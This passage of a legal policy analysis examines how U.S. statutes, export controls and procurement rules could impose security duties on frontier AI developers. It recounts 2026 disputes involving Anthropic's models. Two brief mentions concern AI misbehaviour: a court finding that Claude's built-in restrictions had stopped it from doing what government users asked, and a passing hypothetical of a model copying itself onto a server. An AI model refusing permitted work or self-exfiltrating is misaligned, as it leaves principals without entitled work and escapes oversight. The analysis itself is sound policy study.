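Other parts of the Court's reasoning apply beyond tariffs. No earlier president had found a tariff power in the Act in nearly fifty years, and the Court took this as strong evidence against the tariffs. No president has used the Act to set security standards for a domestic industry's own property either. Roberts also remarked that if "regulate" were as broad as the main dissent suggested, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". A lawyer defending an AI security standard under the Act would have to rely on much the same broad reading.

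### How courts read delegated power now

Until 2024, federal courts often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The case concerned a fisheries statute that let the government put observers on fishing boats. The agency had concluded that it could also make the boat owners pay them. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still give weight to an agency's experience.

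So a court would not defer to the Commerce Department on whether section 705 covers standing reports. But under the decision, when Congress deliberately gives an agency discretion, with words like "appropriate", the court only decides where that discretion ends and whether the agency used it reasonably. Section 705 gives this kind of discretion by letting the president demand what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", for administering the Act. A court would decide for itself whether AI security is within the Act's purposes, but if it is, the president could largely choose what to ask.

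The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle. It requires an agency or president who claims a power of great economic or political importance to show clear authorisation from Congress. The Court has used it to block a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million workers.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude from the doctrine, and from administrative law more generally, that Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could regulate AI. They are writing about licensing, under which a company would need official approval to train or release a model, and their conclusion seems right for that. It is less convincing for reporting requirements, because a questionnaire for at most fifteen companies imposes little burden and doesn't restrict what they do. It is more convincing for a rule requiring SL5, which would make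 an entire industry rebuild its security under a statute that nobody has used in that way before.

The tariff case left the reach of the major questions doctrine in some doubt. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on it, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) points out. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to defeat the tariffs. The three dissenters, Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, would have upheld them, and Kavanaugh argued for an exception to the doctrine in foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs but left open whether it applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

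This probably helps an administration that presents its AI rule as a defence against foreign spies and bases it on the emergency act. It would help much less under the Defense Production Act, which is mainly about domestic industry.

### Secrecy laws

Statutes that make information secret might reach model weights more directly, but most secrecy rules don't cover information that a private party produces independently. The ordinary classification system covers only information that the government owns, controls or had made for it, so an official can't simply classify a private company's model. The Atomic Energy Act goes further, restricting data about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel even when a private person works it out without government help.

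The Atomic Energy Act could perhaps apply to a model that had absorbed restricted weapons data and could reproduce it. Skill at hacking alone wouldn't bring a model under the Act. Mark and Scher treat the Act as a pattern Congress might follow in a new law for AI research, and don't suggest that it already covers such research.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower still in practice. It lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. The process begins with a patent application, and a developer has no reason to file one for its model weights, which it protects by keeping them secret. A new training method might come under the Act if its inventor tried to patent it.

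### How much of the sample duty these powers could carry

A reporting requirement has the firmest legal support. Section 705 lets the president ask developers how they guard their weights and whether anyone has stolen them, and the main dispute is about how often he may ask. The 72-hour deadline is harder to defend on this point because a duty to report future thefts has to be a standing rule. The quarterly cycle that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have been easier to defend as a series of surveys, but a theft early in a quarter might have gone unreported for months.

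Inspection is possible in theory, since section 705 mentions premises and property, but an inspection has to serve the administration of the Act. Officials could plausibly visit a data centre to check that a developer had answered their questions truthfully. They could not cite the developer for weak security, because the Act contains no security standard.

The penalties for refusing are also modest. Wilfully ignoring a demand under section 705 is a crime, for which a company or manager faces a maximum fine of $10,000 and a manager up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a training run, although an executive might take the prison term more seriously. The emergency act allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, but it covers far less of what a developer does.

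The security standard has the weakest legal support. Section 705 lets the president collect information, Title I gives him power over contracts, and the emergency act requires a foreign interest in the property. The president could try to combine these powers, for example by declaring an emergency over foreign theft of AI models and ordering every developer above 10^26 operations to reach SL3. Those companies could afford to challenge the order in court. The president would then have to defend a new use of an old statute, soon after the Supreme Court struck down his tariffs because they relied on too broad a reading of the same law.

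## Export controls on AI models

Export control is the delegated power that the federal government has used to take a frontier model offline. The government also used it to issue a regulation specifically for model weights, but never enforced the regulation.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. The sample duty uses the same threshold. The rule set security conditions for storing such weights abroad, but none for copies that American developers kept in the United States.

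Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). So in June 2026 the regulations still had an entry for model weights, though the department had promised not to enforce it. When the department decided to restrict two of Anthropic's models that month, it relied on other provisions.

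### How the Export Control Reform Act works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the basis for most American controls on civilian technology with military uses. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it has no expiry date, and the president doesn't have to declare an emergency to use it. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021) defines the "items" the Act covers as commodities, software and technology. Technology includes intangible information if it is "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations and a numbered list of controlled items.

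A company exports an item when it ships or transmits it out of the country in any manner. It also exports technology or source code when it releases them to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export" because the law treats the information as having gone to that person's home country. If an engineer from India, working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, opens a file of controlled technology, her employer has exported it to India. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons.

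Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications alongside Commerce, and Congress has asked for decisions within about 30 days. Commerce can attach conditions to a licence and later suspend or revoke it.

The Act also lets Commerce tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item or activity. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately and normally stay private. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains.

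The penalties for violating export controls are much heavier than those for ignoring a survey under the Defense Production Act. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Even if the violation was not wilful, Commerce can impose a civil fine of $300,000 (before inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can bar the company from exporting controlled items.

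A company has few grounds for challenging an "is informed" letter in court. Normally, an agency must invite public comment before it issues a binding rule, and a court can strike the rule down as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. The Act's *Administrative procedure* section (2024) exempts export-control decisions from both the comment requirement and this kind of review. Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers. But the Supreme Court read the exception for claims of exceeded powers very narrowly in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), requiring the challenger to show that the agency went entirely beyond its authority and broke a specific prohibition in a statute.

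### Eighteen days in June 2026

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safety restrictions. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly told the government about one that worked on Fable 5, the weaker and more widely available of Anthropic's two new models.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours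 of refusing (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but didn't explain what they would use them for.

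Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the letter didn't restrict. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff, and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

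Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to proactively look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

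These commitments overlap with the reporting part of the sample duty, but the published accounts include no deadline for reports, no standard for protecting weights and no inspectors. The commitments also bind only Anthropic, which agreed to them while the government was restricting its two best models.

### Is a prompt an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get an item. Section 4817 of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Neither provision applies unless Anthropic was exporting something, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the exported item could be.

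| What Commerce would be controlling | Whom the control would affect | How well it fits the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can open the file, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Well, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Particular answers, such as code for breaking into a computer | Foreign users who get those answers | Arguably, if the answer is information needed to use a controlled item |
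| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, since the weights never leave the developer's servers |

The letter covered use of the running model, the activity the Act fits least well. When somebody in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, only the answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. Businesses have relied on those opinions since. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

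Commerce's best reply is that distillation lets a foreign company copy much of a model's ability from its answers, without stealing the weights. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories distil its models. The Act instructs the president to protect American technological advances from unauthorised transfer to foreigners, and it would be odd if that protection covered theft of the weights but not distillation.

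Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answer a release, and compares the answer to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it through slow and difficult work.

The distillation argument also doesn't justify requiring a licence for ordinary foreign use, such as a Canadian lawyer asking one question. Copying a model takes an enormous number of queries, so the argument might support limits on bulk use or checks on suspicious accounts.

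A theory based on the models' answers, rather than on access to the models, would avoid some of these problems. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user working code for breaking into a computer, the answer itself might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it. But Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name, without identifying particular answers or the controlled items they would help anyone use. The government would have to argue that the filters meant to block such answers were so poor that only a complete ban would work, a point the two sides disputed.

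Members of Congress seem to have thought that the 2018 Act didn't cover remote use. Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025 to extend existing controls to it, and the Office of Sen. McCormick (2025) said that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" the subject. The House passed its own version in January 2026. Courts usually give little weight to a later Congress's view of an earlier law, but this view matched what the bureau had been telling companies since 2009.

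### Could the letter cover every foreigner?

Even if access is an export, the letter's scope is hard to reconcile with the provisions it relies on. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to restrict every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's British engineers. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but call a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

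The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer would probably hide his identity and location, perhaps by using an account in Singapore, and that Anthropic could not reliably detect this. That is a fair argument for checking identities more widely, but a weaker one for shutting out Anthropic's foreign employees. The company already knew who they were and may well have needed them to fix the flaw.

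Section 4817 has no list of countries, so it suits a worldwide control better. But it applies only to technologies that the government has identified as essential to national security. Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires several departments to take part in identifying them, with a period for public comment. Commerce can then impose an interim control by writing to one company, but the text does not provide a similar shortcut for identifying a technology.

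Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He is probably right that "is informed" letters generally don't require one, but if a letter rests on section 4817, Commerce would need to point to some earlier identification of the technology. In 2018 it asked for public comment on a list of candidate technologies that included artificial intelligence, but a request for views on a whole field is weak support for controlling two particular models eight years later.

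### Published models

The regulations don't apply to published software, and the Harvard Law Review calls it plausible that this exclusion covers Fable 5, since the model was widely available. But Anthropic had made only the model's answers available to the public. It kept the weights secret, so customers couldn't download them or pass them on.

The exclusion still creates a problem for Commerce. Commerce needs the use of Fable 5 to count as receiving the model, because otherwise there was no release to control. But on that theory, Anthropic had offered the model to practically anyone who wanted it, which starts to look like publication. Commerce could answer that the terms of use restricted what customers could do with the service, but it could hardly deny that its theory strengthens the case for applying the exclusion.

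The exclusion matters more for open models, whose developers publish the weights. Once anyone can download the weights, there is very little left for export law to control. The Diffusion Rule did not cover open models either.

The Act also includes the emergency law's exemption for informational materials, once as a general limit and once for emerging technologies. The Harvard Law Review, however, describes the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack.

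Three days after the letter, before its text was public, Rozenshtein called the government's authority "facially plausible". The published text weakened the government's case because it confirmed that Lutnick had restricted all foreign access to the models, not just access to their weights. A licence requirement for the weights alone would probably have survived a challenge. The ban on foreign prompting probably should not have survived, but it might have because the Act limits court review.

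### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, and that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models and their answers were informational materials. This was probably its most useful argument, because the exemption for such materials is the kind of specific prohibition that a challenger now has to find.

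Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no court has decided any of these questions. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce can avoid a ruling the same way next time by withdrawing a control after it gets the commitments it wants and before a judge reaches the merits.

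### What the government and Congress did next

On 18 June, while both models were still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking for the evidence behind the decision and the criteria for lifting the control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it would use public rulemaking if it meant to apply the control generally.

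At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Michael likewise agreed in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Both officials were in effect describing the June letter as the penalty for declining to cooperate with an executive order, although the order itself contains none.

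No second letter about an AI model has become public, although such letters are private and a company might prefer to comply quietly. Commerce hasn't replaced the Diffusion Rule's control on weights either. The November regulation deleted the entry for weights and addressed remote access to chips instead. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau regulated remote use by controlling the physical chips, which are undoubtedly exports, and so relied on a much more conventional reading of the Act than the one in the June letter.

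Representative Lawler tried to attach the Remote Access Security Act to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would define remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection. It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips, but the think tank IAPS notes in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that it could also change how the bureau interprets its authority over AI models. The amendment would settle much of the argument about prompts, though Commerce would still need to show that the model itself was a controlled item.

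### Could export law set a security standard?

Commerce could do much more with the Act than it did in June, and with a stronger legal basis. It could put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations back on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests using the regulations' existing holding category for newly controlled items. Commerce could then exempt any developer that protected its weights to SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, admitted inspectors, and reported thefts within 72 hours. The Act allows exceptions to licence requirements and conditions on licences, and it authorises the bureau to demand information, inspect records and search controlled items.

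Almost every frontier developer would have to accept such terms, because almost every one employs foreign researchers. Giving one of them access to the weights would be a deemed export, requiring either a licence or the exemption. The terms also fit the Act's purpose reasonably closely, since foreign governments are the thieves a developer most needs to stop. All three parts of the sample duty would then apply to nearly all the companies it is meant for, without a new statute.

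But this would still be a condition on exporting. A developer that employed only Americans and permanent residents on its model, and kept every copy of the weights in the United States, would need no licence, so the condition would not require it to secure them. Commerce might argue that a company with weak security has "permitted" an illegal export when a foreign spy steals its weights, since the Act forbids permitting a violation. That argument would be strained, because it would mean punishing the victim of a theft, and the penalty would come too late to protect the model.

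Export law also does not address an American who uses a jailbroken model to attack an American hospital, or a model that copies itself onto a server in the United States. The June letter kept Fable 5 from Americans only because Anthropic couldn't separate its customers by nationality. A company that could do so could have obeyed the letter and still offered the same model, with the same flaw, to every American.

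A standard built on licences would also affect foreign staff the most. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could make it very difficult for American laboratories to keep the foreign talent they need. Developers might respond by protecting their weights properly, as intended, or by moving foreigners off the most sensitive work. Because the Act exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedures, a new administration could abandon the standard as quickly as this one abandoned the Diffusion Rule.

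In the view of Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), export controls can't keep frontier AI from spreading, and the country should regulate it better at home. Export controls and domestic regulation overlap on security requirements, because a duty to guard weights at home also keeps them from going abroad. The Commerce Department could start on such a rule now, but Kessler told the July hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

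## Security conditions in government purchasing

Federal agencies buy a good deal of AI and can demand security as a condition of the sale. A company that signs a federal contract must keep to its terms, even if no statute regulates its industry. This power depends on the company wanting the business but, unlike export law, doesn't require anything to cross a border. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to exclude a developer that had refused one of its terms, and two courts disagreed about whether the law allowed it.

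### From an order to a contract clause

A purchasing rule usually starts as a statute or an executive order, but neither adds terms to a contract directly. Officials write the rule into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers most agencies, or into a supplement such as the Pentagon's. The regulation specifies which clauses contracting officers, who sign for the government, must use in which contracts. A company that signs the contract promises to follow its clauses, and may also have to certify that it complies when it bids or asks for payment.

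Many clauses require the main contractor to pass the same terms to its subcontractors. These requirements matter for AI because agencies often use a model through another company. The Pentagon, for example, has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, through partner platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

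One existing Pentagon contract clause is much like the sample duty. It requires contractors to protect sensitive military information to a published federal standard, report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and let the department examine the affected equipment. But the clause protects the military's information, so it would not normally cover the weights of a commercial model.

A contractor that breaks a security clause can lose the contract and, in serious cases, the right to bid for other contracts. If it knowingly misstates its security to get paid, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former cybersecurity manager's claim that it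 had misrepresented its compliance with such clauses.

This kind of enforcement would suit weight security, because a developer's engineers know whether the controls described on paper exist. But the law punishes only lying about security, so a developer that admits it falls short risks only losing the contract.

### What counts as "economy and efficiency"

To impose a purchasing rule that Congress hasn't ordered, a president usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. Its purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying what it needs, and it lets the president set policies he considers necessary for that purpose. Courts disagree about how closely a condition has to relate to economy and efficiency.

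The broad reading of the president's power under the Act comes from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter, trying to slow inflation, had ordered companies with federal contracts above $5 million to follow his otherwise voluntary limits on wages and prices. Unions sued. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the order because lower wages and prices would probably save the government money, which gave the order a "sufficiently close nexus" to the Act's goals. The court added that its ruling did not give the president unlimited power. In 1996 it struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because the order conflicted with federal labour law.

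Courts read the Act more narrowly in cases from the pandemic. In September 2021 President Biden required federal contractors, who employ about a fifth of American workers, to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. The theory was that healthy workers miss fewer days and so do cheaper, better work. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits kept the mandate blocked for the states and companies that had challenged it. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act concerns the efficiency of the government's own buying, not the efficiency of its contractors. The Fifth and Eleventh relied on the major questions doctrine, and the Fifth objected that the same theory would let a president order contractors' employees to lose weight.

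The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023. Biden revoked it the next month, and the court then withdrew its ruling as moot, so the Supreme Court never settled the disagreement. A president who used the Act to make contractors secure their weights would probably get different answers in different courts.

| Reading of the Act | A rule for models the government buys | A rule for everything the developer trains |
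|---|---|---|
| *Kahn*: a close link to economy and efficiency is enough | Very likely valid | Arguable |
| Sixth Circuit: the Act concerns how the government buys | Probably valid, as a specification of the product | Probably invalid |
| Fifth and Eleventh Circuits: a sweeping new condition needs clear authorisation | Probably valid | Doubtful, and more so the higher the security level |

The link is easy to show for a model that an agency uses. Someone who steals the model's weights can practise attacks on a private copy, and someone who tampers with them may force the agency to replace the model. The link is much harder to show for a model that no agency has bought. The real reason for protecting that model would be national security, which is not the Act's test. A president could answer that Carter's order covered a contractor's wages and prices generally, not just those on federal work.

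A rule on weights would also affect far fewer companies than the vaccine mandate did, but requiring a whole company to reach SL5 would still be a very large demand to justify by the word "efficient".

### What agencies now require when they buy AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets government-wide purchasing policy through memoranda to agencies. Two of its 2025 memoranda cover AI purchasing, but neither sets a standard for protecting model weights. In M-25-22, issued in April, the office tells civilian agencies to favour American AI, avoid dependence on a single vendor, and stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data without consent. The other, issued in December, concerns the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models.

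The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, has gone further and written a contract clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), used the April memorandum's category of American AI systems. After two rounds of public comment, GSA issued the clause in late September as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that takes effect without a formal rulemaking. GSA can rescind it just as easily, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The clause officially took effect on 19 October, but contracting officers could use it earlier and could add it to existing contracts.

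The GSA's AI contract clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, notes that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service and that a contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. Will adds that the contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails. The government may run automated tests on the model and may suspend its use at any time.

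These terms resemble all three parts of the sample duty, but they protect the government's data. During the comment period, an Nvidia executive argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely follows that principle. The theft of a developer's weights might not trigger a report if the thief didn't touch any agency's data. The tests examine how the model answers, so an inspector could not use them to judge whether a training cluster is secure.

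### The Pentagon's security framework

Congress has been more direct about the Pentagon. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI the department acquires. He must then amend the Pentagon's acquisition rules, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow the framework (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). Because this requirement is in a statute, the Pentagon doesn't need to prove any link to economy and efficiency.

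The section defines AI technology to include the source code, the training data, the methods used to build the system, and "numerical parameters (including model weights)". The framework must address insider threats, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, such as those that handle intelligence. That suggests SL4 or SL5, though Congress used neither label.

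Congress also told the Pentagon to build on its existing scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Under that scheme, outside assessors examine many contractors, and government assessors examine those with the most sensitive work. So section 1513 could support all three parts of the sample duty, including inspection.

Its weakness is that Congress set no deadline for either the framework or the contract rules, as Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* points out. The only date was 16 June 2026, when the Secretary's progress update to the defence committees was due, and he doesn't have to publish that update. The certification scheme is a discouraging precedent, since Congress ordered it in December 2019 and the Pentagon didn't begin putting it into contracts until November 2025. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how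 much it would slow AI development, which gives a reluctant Pentagon a lawful reason to require less.

Two neighbouring provisions do have deadlines. One requires a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days and a report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The other requires a framework for assessing AI models, which includes security requirements, by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Both provisions mainly direct the Pentagon's own staff.

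The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. It would also create a framework for quickly putting new models onto Pentagon platforms, with security as one of several aims. The subcommittee draft does not speed up section 1513. An amendment from Representative Bynum would make an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of a system's components, a condition of Pentagon contracts.

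### Anthropic and the power to exclude

The government can decline to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. Two statutes also let it treat a supplier as a security risk and exclude that supplier from other companies' federal work. The Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic in March 2026, three months before the Commerce Department sent the company its export letter.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was over how the military could use Claude, not how Anthropic secured it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare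 and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the two formal designations on 3 March.

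| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases it covers | Technology for national security systems | Information technology for the Pentagon generally |
| Where Anthropic had to sue | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | Injunction against the designation, 26 March | No stay of the designation, 8 April |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by 2–1 |

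Both designations proved narrower than Hegseth's announcement. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* reports that government lawyers conceded in California that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under § 3252, they could also use it as a general tool for writing military software. Section 4713 may prohibit that second use, because the related contract clause bans a designated company's products "as part of the performance" of a contract. A contractor that finds such a product has three business days to report it.

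In March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the § 3252 designation and the two announcements. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur. The GSA restored Anthropic's products on 3 April. Five days later, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but gave more weight to the government's security interests, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The court did not rule on the merits, but it sped up the case.

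In August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The Pentagon's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, and the government had since dropped the memorandum's main claim, that Anthropic kept secret access to models it had delivered. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had kept pursuing a contract with the company after calling it a threat. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal.

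Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. A month later, the D.C. Circuit took much the same view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a recent dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. On this account, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

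The two courts described the technology differently. Lin treated the limits on military use as purely contractual, because Anthropic can't enforce them on Claude Gov or see how the Pentagon uses it. In her court, the government repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency had been using the ordinary commercial model. Katsas is right that training shapes what a model will do regardless of the contract. But this is true of every developer's models, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon designated only one company.

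The judges disagreed about the definition of supply chain risk in § 4713. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that only Anthropic's conduct matters, whatever its motives. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant hostile acts carried out by deception. Henderson's reading seems better, since a licence term that a company negotiates openly has little in common with sabotage. In the majority's favour, Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

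CCIA, a technology industry group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way of coercing contractors. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), Morse expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

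If the ruling stands, a developer that rejects a weight-security clause the Pentagon considers essential could lose its place in other contractors' military work as well as its own contract. The Pentagon would have a stronger case than it had against Anthropic if weak security let a foreign spy alter a model the military uses, because that would be sabotage even on Henderson's reading. Theft alone is harder to call sabotage, because copying the weights leaves the Pentagon's system working as before. The statute also requires the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, so it would usually have to explain why a stricter contract clause was not enough.

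### Developers and models outside the contract

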